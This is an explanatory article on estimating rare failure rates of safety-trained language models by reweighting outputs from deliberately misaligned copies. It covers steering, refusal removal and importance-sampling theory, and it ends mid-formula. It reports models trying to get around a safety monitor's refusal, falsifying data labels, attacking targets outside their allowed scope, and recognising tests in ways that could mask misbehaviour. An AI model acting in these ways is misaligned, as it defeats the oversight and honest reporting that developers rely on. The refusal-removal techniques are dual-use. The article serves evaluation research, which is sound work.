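# Using deliberately misaligned variants of a language model to measure the original

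## Why altered copies are used to measure rare failures

AI safety researchers sometimes study a deliberately worsened copy of a safety-trained language model to learn about the original. They steer the copy, retrain it or blend it with another model until it readily does something the original almost never does, such as helping with a crime or writing insecure code. They do this because a well-trained model may misbehave so seldom that counting its failures directly takes hundreds of thousands or even millions of attempts. The obvious difficulty is that these failures come from the copy rather than the original.

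A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two answers to the same question will therefore differ, mostly in wording and occasionally in substance. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 and complies once, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal. Each prompt therefore has a *failure rate*, the probability that the model's output counts as a failure, rather than a single safe or unsafe answer.

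The *target model* is the original, safety-trained model whose behaviour researchers want to measure, and a *variant* is a copy they have altered to misbehave more often. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from a model, such as a chatbot's answer or an agent's full run of actions. The *failure event* is the set of outputs that count as the misbehaviour being measured. A *judge*, which may be a simple program or another language model, decides whether an output belongs to that set. Let p(x | c) be the probability that the target gives output x to prompt c, and let h(x) equal 1 if the judge marks x as a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate for prompt c is then the sum of p(x | c) · h(x) over all possible outputs x.

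### What direct sampling costs

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is *direct sampling*. A researcher draws n rollouts from the target, runs the judge on each, and divides the number of failures by n. This works well when failures are common, but when they are rare the researcher usually finds none in n rollouts, which is consistent with a range of failure rates.

When a test finds no failures, we can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent rollouts contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians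 call the rule of three. A thousand rollouts without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

Estimating the failure rate takes considerably more rollouts than putting a limit on it. With n rollouts and a true rate p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for small p is about 1/√(np) of the rate itself. Relative precision therefore depends on np, the expected number of failures. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 expected failures, or n = 100/p rollouts, so a failure ten times rarer needs ten times as many rollouts for the same relative precision.

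Consider a failure rate of one in a million and a service that handles a million queries a day. The expected number of failures is one a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and over a week it rises to 99.9%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same case to argue that very rare failures still matter at scale. They equate the chance of a failure with the expected count, which is a fair approximation only when the expected count is far below one, but their point stands. (The sum also treats every query as equally risky. Real queries have different failure rates, and the expected daily count is the total of all of them.)

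Showing by direct sampling that the failure rate is below one in a million would take three million rollouts without a failure. Measuring the rate to within 10% would take about 100 million rollouts, equal to a hundred days of the service's entire traffic, and a judge would have to read every output. A developer can run thousands of rollouts per test, perhaps hundreds of thousands, while its users generate millions.

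Small samples can also hide a difference between two models' failure rates. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small open model to write a particular piece of security code correctly, then tested whether the training had made insecure answers rarer. Two thousand rollouts typically produced no failures from the model before or after training, so the two versions looked identical. Telling them apart took a few hundred thousand rollouts in total.

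### Asking the same question 10,000 times

An experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much a test can miss if it takes only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful questions that a safe model should refuse, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, meaning wording designed to get around a model's safety training. For each request, the researchers first took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. They then drew 10,000 random answers at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A small language model fine-tuned for StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

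| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers were harmful for only five of the 313 requests (1.6%), so a tester who looked only at those would have concluded that the model handled nearly every request safely. Yet for about three quarters of the requests, at least one of 10,000 sampled answers was harmful. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 samples it gave them to more.

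The percentages in the right-hand column depend on how many responses the researchers sampled. A request with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of showing a failure in 10,000 draws, while a request with a rate of one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance. More sampling would have raised the percentages. By the rule of three, even a request that produced nothing harmful in 10,000 draws has an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate. Each percentage is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response, so 74.0% does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B complies three times out of four. It complies with many of these requests only a handful of times in thousands of draws.

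Angell and colleagues list the judge's fallibility among their limitations, and the problem gets worse as failures get rarer. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests as having a harmful answer, even if every answer were harmless. The result for Olmo-3-7B is somewhat reassuring, because the same judge flagged nothing for 82% of that model's requests, which would be very unlikely if its false alarms were that frequent. Other models' answers may be harder to judge, though. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about forging identity papers by warning that this is illegal and then giving general steps. The answer scored exactly 0.75 and counted as harmful. Whether such an answer is a real failure or a borderline one makes little difference when failures are common, but it can determine the result when an estimate rests on three or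 four of them.

The experiment took more than three million rollouts for each model. That is feasible for small open models giving short answers, but much less feasible for a large model that works for an hour on each task.

### Plain counts in system cards

Developers mostly report rare failures as simple counts, published in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerns Auto-review, a model that blocks unsafe commands from another model working as a coding agent. Each run starts just after Auto-review has refused a command. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

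In a larger test from the same card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor grade the model's behaviour for severity from 0 to 4. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, a rate of 0.063%, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thirty-four flags are enough for a usable estimate, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.09%. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which is reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the severity 4 rate is about one in 18,000 tasks, which is far too high to show that such behaviour would be absent from millions of tasks. The limit also applies to an average over many different tasks, each run once, so a few of them could have a much higher failure rate without being noticed.

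The same statistical limits apply to outside testers. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It found no cases in 20,000 further runs with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do. Here the zero result is informative, because it puts an upper limit of 0.015% on the failure rate, well below the 0.17% in the original runs. The UK AI Security Institute saw the model attack simulated targets outside its assigned scope in 2 of 500 runs, even though the instructions ruled out using the internet. Two failures in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 1.4%, nearly a thirtyfold range.

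A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Larger samples would not fully solve this problem. Apollo found that the model often remarked in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and a model that behaves better under test will have a low failure rate there however many rollouts the testers draw. Altered copies can reduce the sampling needed, but they do not by themselves make a test more realistic. The card remains a fair guide to current models, since Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing the November 2026 system card, that the successor models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations.

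### Ways of making a variant

Researchers can collect failures in far fewer rollouts from a variant that fails more often than the target model. If the target fails once in 100,000 rollouts, a researcher needs about ten million rollouts to collect 100 failures, but only about a thousand with a variant that fails once in ten.

Researchers can produce a misaligned variant in several ways. The simplest is prompting, which adds instructions that encourage the misbehaviour without changing the model itself. Activation steering shifts the model's internal activations as it writes, to push its output towards a chosen trait. Researchers can also suppress the internal signal that leads a model to decline harmful requests, or use a "helpful-only" version that complies with requests the released model would refuse. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples or rewards, which changes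 its weights, the numbers that training sets. Finally, researchers can combine logits, the scores that models give each possible next token. They run two related models side by side, typically one from before safety training and one from after it, and combine their scores for each token in a way that exaggerates whatever the safety training reduced.

All of these methods can be applied mildly or strongly. A stronger alteration usually produces more failures for the same money, but it also makes the copy less like the model people will use.

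### Four different inferences

Researchers have drawn at least four kinds of inference from variants, depending on the question. These inferences need different assumptions, and evidence that supports one may not support another.

Some researchers use importance sampling to estimate the target's failure rate. They sample from the variant and correct for how much more often it produces each output than the target does. If the variant gives a particular harmful answer a thousand times as often as the target, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues do this with steered copies. The researcher has to know the probability of every sampled output under both models, and the variant has to be capable of every failure the target is capable of. A kind of failure that never appears in the variant's output adds nothing to the estimate, even if it accounts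 for most of the target's failures.

Extrapolation is another way to estimate the target model's failure rate. Suppose a variant fails in 10% of rollouts at a strong setting, 1% at a weaker one and 0.1% at a weaker one still. If the next step down is the unaltered target, a researcher might estimate its failure rate at 0.01% without having seen it fail. Reichherzer and colleagues use a refined form of this method alongside reweighting. The estimate depends on the assumption that the trend keeps the same shape beyond the measured settings, which it may not.

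Altered copies are also used to measure a ceiling on capability, which is the most the model could do for a malicious user if its safeguards were gone, rather than a failure rate. Testers use a copy that does not refuse, or one trained to be as capable as possible at the harmful task. This is now part of normal pre-release testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes results from an unreleased copy of OpenAI's model that had no biological safeguards. Anthropic tested a helpful-only variant of its model Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns, and reported in September 2026 that it scored within the range the company associates with one of its risk thresholds. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people as its targets. The measured ceiling will be too low if the testers failed to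 draw out the most the model can do, or if the alteration damaged the model's abilities.

Researchers also use variants to test auditing techniques. They plant a known fault in a copy and check whether a technique finds it, which they could not do with the target because nobody knows what faults it has. The result shows how well the technique works on the copy, but not whether the target has the planted fault or how often that fault would show. For the result to carry over to the target, the planted fault has to be about as hard to find as one that arose in ordinary training. If it is easier to find, the technique will look better than it is.

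## What reweighting a variant's outputs requires

Importance sampling has the most exact theory of the four inferences. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces its use for small probabilities back to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950. The theory specifies when reweighted failures give the target's failure rate, and it explains how a batch of rollouts can show no obvious problem and still give an estimate several times too low.

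### The estimator

As before, the target's failure rate for a fixed prompt is μ = Σ p(x) · h(x), where h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let q(x) be the probability that the variant produces output x. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged, provided that q(x) is not zero:

μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the variant's outputs instead of the target's. A researcher can therefore draw N rollouts x₁, …, x_N from the variant and compute

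μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The ratio w(x) is the *importance weight*, and the distribution q that supplies the samples is the *proposal*. Each failure adds its weight to the sum, and harmless outputs add nothing. Every term has an expected value of μ, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it averages to μ over many repetitions of the experiment, though any single run may be far off.

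Language models suit the method because both models assign an exact probability to any given text. In many other fields, researchers know p and q only up to an unknown constant, which they cancel by dividing by the sum of the weights. This normalised version works poorly for rare failures because the weights of all the harmless outputs then affect the result. Hesterberg tested both versions by estimating the 1% chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, using 40 draws from a normal distribution shifted towards that region. The unnormalised estimate had a mean squared error of 0.068 (in squared percentage points), against 2.475 for 40 ordinary draws. Normalising the weights raised the error to 4.14, which is worse than ordinary sampling.

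### Failures that the variant cannot produce

The derivation divides by q(x), so the variant must give a positive probability to every failure the target could produce. A model's *support* is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Angell and colleagues state the stricter rule that the variant's support must include every output the target can produce, harmless or not. The plain estimate does not require this, but the stricter rule has the advantage of not depending on what the judge counts as a failure.

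If some of the target's failures lie outside the variant's support, the estimate converges to the rate of the remaining failures. Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 rollouts and the variant cannot produce four fifths of those failures. The estimate will then converge to one in 50,000, and more rollouts will make it more precise but won't correct the error. A gap in support can only lower the expected estimate, so this error always makes the target look safer than it is.

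An unmodified language model has no such gaps. It turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. This gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle the model could write any sequence of tokens.

The gaps come from the software that picks the tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable next tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 95%. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero. If a certain failure always begins with a token that the variant's top-p setting cuts off, the variant will never produce that failure, even if the target sometimes does. Applying the same truncation to both models does not solve the problem, because they rank the tokens differently. Sampling from the variant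 without truncation avoids it.

The target's probabilities, on the other hand, have to reflect the settings under which people will use it. If the deployed model runs with top-p sampling, a failure containing a token that this setting removes has a weight of zero, however often the variant produces it. Temperature also matters, because dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 makes probable tokens more probable and improbable ones rarer. If one of two possible tokens has a 1% chance at temperature 1.0, its chance falls to about 0.14% at 0.7. For a failure that depends on that token, an estimate made at temperature 1.0 would be about seven times too high for a service running at 0.7.

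### Where the variance comes from

Full support is a weak requirement, since a probability of one in a trillion satisfies it. What matters in practice is how the variant distributes its probability among the failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show this by splitting the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²(q\*‖q_E)/r ]

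Here r is the variant's failure rate, q\*(x) is the probability that the target's output is x given that it failed, and q_E(x) is the same probability for the variant. The chi-square divergence χ²(q\*‖q_E) is the average of (q\*(x)/q_E(x) − 1)² over the variant's failures, and it is zero only if q\* and q_E are the same.

For every failure x, p(x) = μ · q\*(x) and q(x) = r · q_E(x), so its weight is (μ/r) · q\*(x)/q_E(x). Squaring this weight, averaging over the variant's rollouts and subtracting μ² gives the formula's two terms.

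Yang and colleagues call the term (1 − r)/r event scarcity. It is the ordinary noise in counting how many of N rollouts fail. It equals 1.5 at a failure rate of 40% and 9,999 at a rate of one in 10,000. The other term, weight dispersion, measures how unevenly the variant has amplified the target's failures. This term is zero if the variant has made every failure a thousand times more likely, because all failures then have the same weight, but it can be very large if the variant has made some failures a million times more likely and others no more likely.

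Direct sampling is the special case where the variant is the target itself. The dispersion is then zero, r equals μ, and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/N. Comparing this with the general formula shows that importance sampling reduces the variance only if the variant fails more than 1 + χ² times as often as the target. A variant that fails 4,000 times as often therefore helps only if 1 + χ² is below 4,000.

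A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the target produces them. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single rollout would give the answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, but researchers should aim for a variant that approximates it by failing often, and in the same ways and proportions as the target. Yang and colleagues call this match with the target's failures *coverage*, and Reichherzer and colleagues have measured a version of it in real models.

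### A variant that favours the wrong failure

Suppose a model can give away dangerous instructions in two ways. In mode A it complies bluntly, and in mode B it gives a warning first and then complies. The target uses mode B more often than mode A. Steering has made mode A extremely common in the variant and mode B rarer than in the target. Within each mode, the individual outputs have the same relative probabilities in the variant as in the target.

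| | Target's rate | Variant's rate | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mode B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 |
| All failures | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.4 | – |

A researcher draws 1,000 rollouts from the variant. About 400 are mode A failures, and together they contribute 400 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, to the estimate. The chance that none of the 1,000 rollouts is a mode B failure is (1 − 4 × 10⁻⁶)^1,000, or about 99.6%. In almost every run, the researcher therefore reports a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is five times too low. In the remaining 0.4% of runs, the sample includes a single mode B failure with a weight of 20. It adds 20/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 0.02, which is about 200 times too high.

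These errors cancel on average, because 99.6% of 2 × 10⁻⁵ plus 0.4% of 0.02 is 10⁻⁴, the true rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, but it is almost never close to that rate.

In the variance formula, the scarcity term is only 1.5, but the dispersion term is much larger. Mode B makes up 80% of the target's failures but about one in 100,000 of the variant's, so the chi-square divergence is about 64,000, and dividing by r gives a dispersion term of 160,000. The two terms sum to about 160,000, compared with 9,999 for direct sampling, so the variance is 16 times as high even though failures are 4,000 times more common in the variant. A standard error of 10% would take 16 million rollouts from the variant, compared with one million from the target.

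Repeating the experiment would probably not reveal the problem either. In 100 repetitions of 1,000 rollouts, there is a 67% chance that mode B never appears, in which case all 100 estimates would agree closely and be about five times too low. Even a researcher who knew the true rate could be misled. Yang and colleagues point out that an underestimate adds at most 1 to the squared relative error, while an estimate 100 times too high adds 9,801. The average error therefore depends on rare, extreme overestimates, which a limited number of repetitions may miss. Here the true average is about 160, but repetitions that all missed mode B would give 0.64. The true average for direct sampling with 1,000 rollouts is about 10, so reweighting would look better than direct sampling when it is actually worse.

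Statisticians have known about this danger for decades. A standard way to build a proposal is to use large deviations theory to find the most likely way for a rare event to happen, then make that path common. In *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, Glasserman and Wang (1997) constructed cases in which this method provably does badly. In some, the variance shrinks more slowly than under direct sampling as the event gets rarer. In others, it grows or is even infinite. The variance cannot be infinite for a language model with a length limit and full support, because there are only finitely many outputs, but it can be so large that the difference doesn't matter. In all of the examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way, and the method neglects the less likely paths. Glasserman and Wang propose alternative estimators that give those paths explicit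 weight.

The neglected path can be as likely as the one the method finds. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) describe an adaptive method that improves its proposal in rounds. The task is to estimate the probability that at least one of two independent normal variables exceeds 6. Both variables are equally likely to exceed 6, but the proposal concentrates on one of them, so the estimate is about half the true probability. Each round uses only the rare events already found, so nothing in the data moves the proposal towards the other variable.

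### Why the usual checks miss the problem

Importance sampling has a standard health check, the *effective sample size*. It estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative as the weighted ones at hand:

n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

n_e equals n if all n weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than all the others combined. Researchers can apply the formula to all rollouts or only to the failures, but for a failure rate, the failures' weights are what matter.

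In the two-mode example, a typical run has 400 failures, all with a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the effective sample size is 400 out of 400. If a run includes a mode B failure, that failure's weight is so much larger than the others that the effective sample size drops to about 1. Runs that miss most of the target's failures therefore pass the check, while the only runs that find them fail it. Yang and colleagues show that with unlimited samples the ratio n_e/n among failures would be 1/(1 + χ²), which is about one in 64,000 for this variant. They use the ratio to adjust the training of their own variants, but warn that it cannot show that the samples cover failures nobody has observed.

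Owen notes that the derivation of the effective sample size formula treats the weights as fixed numbers, but an output's weight and whether it counts as a failure both depend on the output. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) re-examines the approximation behind the formula, which is popular largely because it is simple. The formula does not account for the quantity researchers want to estimate or for how varied the samples are.

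The estimated standard error misses the problem too. For a typical run in the example it is about 4% of the estimate, which gives a 95% interval from 1.85 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.15 × 10⁻⁵. The true rate is about 100 standard errors away. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will very probably fall below it by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, whatever the two distributions are. Since some problems need far more samples than others, a low estimated variance cannot reliably show that a sample is large enough. The sample size in the theorem is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so this is an objection in principle, but the paper's worked examples show the same failure at ordinary sample sizes.

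Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest looking instead at the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated batches, and trusting the estimate once this share is below a threshold such as 1%. They also give a case where this test fails. The proposal is uniform over N points, while the target puts slightly more than half of its probability on the last point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until the last point is drawn, every weight is exactly one half, so the largest share is tiny and the test can pass too early.

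The one clue in that case is the average weight. Over all of the proposal's outputs, the expected weight is 1, so an average of one half shows that about half of the target's probability is missing. This check doesn't work for rare failures. Mode B accounts for only 0.008% of the target's outputs, so missing it lowers the average weight by less than one part in 10,000, which is too little to notice.

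### Overestimates have a limit and underestimates do not

Even when coverage is poor, the probability that the estimate is at least c times the true rate μ is no more than 1/c. This follows from Markov's inequality, because the estimate cannot be negative and its expected value is μ. If such overestimates were more common, they alone would push the average above μ. In the two-mode example, estimates about 200 times too high can occur in at most 0.5% of runs, and they occur in 0.4%.

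Researchers can get a rough lower limit on the failure rate by dividing the estimate by 20. The result is below the true rate at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the variant cannot produce some failures, because missing them only lowers the expected estimate. The weights must be correct, and the researchers must draw the rollouts after choosing the variant. The 95% guarantee applies to each estimate separately, so among estimates for 300 prompts, as many as 15 could be 20 times too high without contradicting it.

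Reweighting offers no matching guarantee against underestimates. If the target produced mode A at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the same variant would give an estimate of the failure rate about 4,000 times too low in 99.6% of runs. A high estimate is therefore credible evidence of a problem, but a low one is reassuring only with separate evidence of good coverage.

### Long outputs

The weight of a complete output is the product of one ratio for each token:

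w(x) = [p(x₁)/q(x₁)] · [p(x₂ | x₁)/q(x₂ | x₁)] · …

Small differences between the models therefore compound. Suppose the KL divergence between the variant and the target, measured on the variant's own outputs, averages 0.1 nats per token. A typical token then has a ratio of about e⁻⁰·¹, or 0.90. Over 100 tokens, the typical weight is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. Since the expected weight over all outputs is still 1, rare outputs must have extremely large weights.

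The variant is meant to make failures more common, so small weights do no harm if all failures share them. Weights that differ from one failure to another make the estimate less precise. Suppose the logarithm of the weight varies among the variant's failures with a standard deviation of 0.3 per token, independently at each token. Over 100 tokens, the standard deviation is 3. If the logarithms are normally distributed, 1 + χ² is then e⁹, or about 8,100, so the variant would have to fail 8,100 times as often as the target to match the precision of direct sampling. Over 200 tokens, it would have to fail about 66 million times as often.

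It therefore helps to alter only what causes the failure. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks of random duration, planned to take 15 days, and estimates the probability that it takes more than 70. Making all ten tasks four times longer on average gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 simulations, and a single simulation carried 43% of the total weight. Effective sample size does catch this kind of problem, because the extreme weights are in the sample. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 simulations, Owen estimated the probability at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 1% of the estimate and a variance roughly 1,200 times lower than with direct sampling.

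Angell and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. One option is to have the variant write only the first few tokens and the target write the rest. After the handover, both probabilities are the same, so every further ratio is 1 and the weight stops changing. This suits failures that depend on how an answer begins, but it would help less with an agent whose mistake comes hours into a task.

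### How many rollouts are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis also worked out how large a sample importance sampling needs. For a rare event, the answer is roughly e^D, where D is the KL divergence from the target's failures to the variant's outputs:

D = Σ q\*(x) · ln[q\*(x)/q(x)]

This splits into ln(1/r) plus the KL divergence between the two distributions over failures. The required number of rollouts is therefore about 1/r, the number needed to see one failure, times a factor that grows with the mismatch between the variant's failures and the target's. If the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average, the estimate will probably be accurate with far more rollouts than this and probably wrong with far fewer.

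This measure can give a much smaller required sample than the variance does. One of their examples uses 100 tosses of a fair coin to learn about a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL divergence between the two is 8.2 nats, so the required sample is in the thousands, whereas a calculation based on the variance gives almost three million. The difference comes from outcomes so rare under both coins that they hardly affect a typical estimate but still inflate its variance.

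In the two-mode example, D is about 9.6 nats, which suggests about 15,000 rollouts. That is far too few, since 94% of samples of that size would contain no mode B failure. The theorem's condition does not hold here because the weights take two widely separated values, neither near the average. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found an exact condition that covers such cases. The number of rollouts must be much larger than q\*(x)/q(x) for nearly all of the failures the target would produce. This ratio is 200,000 for mode B, which makes up 80% of those failures, compared with 10,000 for every failure under direct sampling.

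Beh and colleagues also show that the variant's failure rate is at least e^−D, so a variant that closely matches the target's failures must fail often. But a variant can fail often without closely matching the target's failures, as the blunt variant does.

Researchers cannot use these results to choose the number of rollouts for a given test. The results describe the limiting behaviour of a series of ever harder problems, and their constants are too large to be practical. Owen calculates that a 95% guarantee from one version of the theorem would take more than six trillion times e^D samples. Applying the results also requires knowledge of the target's failures, which the researchers lack. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this limitation.

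### Mixing in the target

A simple precaution limits the damage from poor coverage. Hesterberg proposes a *defensive mixture*, in which a fraction α of the samples come from the target and the rest from the altered distribution. For a language model, the software picks one of the two models at random before each rollout, and that model writes the whole output. The proposal is then α · p(x) + (1 − α) · q(x), and the weight is

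w(x) = p(x) / [α · p(x) + (1 − α) · q(x)]

The denominator is at least α · p(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. The researcher has to use this formula for every rollout, whichever model wrote it. Weighting the variant's rollouts by p(x)/q(x) instead would also give an unbiased estimate, but a mode B failure from the variant would still have a weight of 20.

| Source of 1,000 rollouts | Chance of seeing mode B | Weight of a mode B failure | Variance relative to direct sampling |
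|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 7.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Variant | 0.4% | 20 | 16 |
| Even mixture of whole outputs | 4.1% | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Drawing half the rollouts from the target and half from the variant reduces the variance from 16 times that of direct sampling to about 1.5 times. The highest likely estimate falls from 200 times too high to about 19 times. But 96% of runs still contain no mode B failure, and those runs give an estimated rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a perfect effective sample size. The only mode B failures in the mixture are those in the rollouts drawn from the target, plus a few from the variant.

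The precaution makes the estimate less precise when the variant is good. If the variant failed 40% of the time in exactly the target's proportions, an even mixture would halve its failure rate and multiply the variance by about 2.7. Hesterberg generally uses an α between 0.1 and 0.5, and in his test on the normal distribution the loss of precision was small. Adding 10% of ordinary draws raised the mean squared error for the 1% probability from 0.068 to 0.075, and adding half raised it to 0.13, still far below the 2.475 of ordinary sampling. Mixing helped when he used the same shifted distribution to estimate the average of the variable. It reduced the error from about 16 to 0.096 with 10% ordinary draws, compared with 0.025 for ordinary draws alone. Researchers who reuse a variant built for one kind of failure to measure another take a similar risk.

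Angell and colleagues instead combine the models' probabilities at every token. This also guarantees full support, because each token keeps at least a fraction α of its probability under the target. But the limit on the weights is much weaker. The probability ratio at each token can be as high as 1/α, so the weight of an output with T tokens can be as high as α^−T. With an α of one half and 100 tokens, that is about 10³⁰, compared with 2 for an even mixture of whole outputs. Actual weights will usually be far below this limit, but the method gives no useful protection against a failure that the variant avoids at many successive tokens.

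To find mode B, researchers need a proposal that produces it. Owen recommends mixtures with a separate component for each known way the event can happen, and cites a study of electrical grids that distinguished about 5,000 such ways. In the two-mode example, researchers could train a second variant that produces mode B 40% of the time and draw half of the rollouts from each variant. Each mode would then appear in about a fifth of the rollouts, and the variance would be about 4,000 times lower than with direct sampling. But to build the second variant, they would have to know or suspect that the target sometimes complies after a warning.

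## Steered copies of five open models

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used the failures of weaker systems to test a stronger one, in simulations of a car and a humanoid robot. The finished robot controller fell about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely for direct testing to reveal which starting positions were dangerous. Earlier versions had fallen much more often during training, so the researchers trained a network on those falls to predict which starting positions were risky. They tested the finished controller mostly on those positions and reweighted the results. Finding one failure took about 3,100 times fewer attempts than random testing for the robot and 198 times fewer for the car. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three took 34 times fewer attempts for the robot and 14 times fewer for the car. The approach assumes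 that the weaker versions fail "in related ways" to the finished one, and the researchers acknowledge that it would not be enough if the failures looked nothing alike.

In those experiments, the weaker versions only guided the search for failures, and every failure in the estimate came from the finished system. Angell and colleagues, who presented their method at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, instead take the failures from a weaker copy and use the target only for the probabilities that turn those failures into an estimate. The UK AI Security Institute has given the work a grant to evaluate "safe" models with their "unsafe alter egos". The grant comes from the Alignment Project, which had £27 million when it announced its first 60 awards, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

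### Steering the copy

The variant is a copy of the target, steered without retraining. To find a steering direction, the researchers record the model's internal activations on two contrasting sets of examples and take the difference between the averages. Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones gives a direction linked to refusing, which they partly remove from the copy's activations as it writes. For a trait such as sycophancy, they compare answers that show the trait with answers that don't, and add the resulting direction to the copy's activations.

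Three settings control how far the copy departs from the target. The steering strength determines how much of the direction the copy removes or adds. The mixing share is the weight that the target's probabilities receive at each token. The switching point is the number of tokens after which the target writes the rest.

Stronger steering makes failures more common but also less like the target's. As in the two-mode example from the previous section, a copy that has almost stopped refusing may comply at once where the target would usually give a warning first. Steering also changes the probabilities of words unrelated to complying, which makes the weights more uneven.

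The invented figures below show how this can cancel out the benefit of more failures. They are based on the assumptions that the target fails once in 10,000 rollouts and that the failures' weights are log-normally distributed.

| Steering | Variant's failure rate | Standard deviation of the log weights | Rollouts for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Weak | 2% | 1 | 13,500 |
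| Moderate | 20% | 1.5 | 4,600 |
| Strong | 80% | 3 | 1,010,000 |

The strongly steered copy fails 8,000 times as often as the target, yet it needs about as many rollouts as direct sampling.

### Choosing the settings

Angell and colleagues choose the settings with the *cross-entropy method*, a standard technique for rare events. The method looks for the settings that bring the variant closest to the perfect proposal described earlier, as measured by KL divergence. Let φ stand for the three settings, q_φ for the resulting variant and q\* for the distribution of the target's failures. Then

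KL(q\*‖q_φ) = constant − Σ q\*(x) · ln q_φ(x)

The best settings are therefore those that give the target's failures the highest average log probability. This divergence is also the quantity D that determines roughly how many rollouts importance sampling needs.

The researchers don't have a sample of the target's failures, so they run a pilot in which each rollout comes from a variant with randomly chosen settings. They then score every combination of settings on a grid:

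L(φ) = −(1/k) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ) · ln q_φ(xᵢ)

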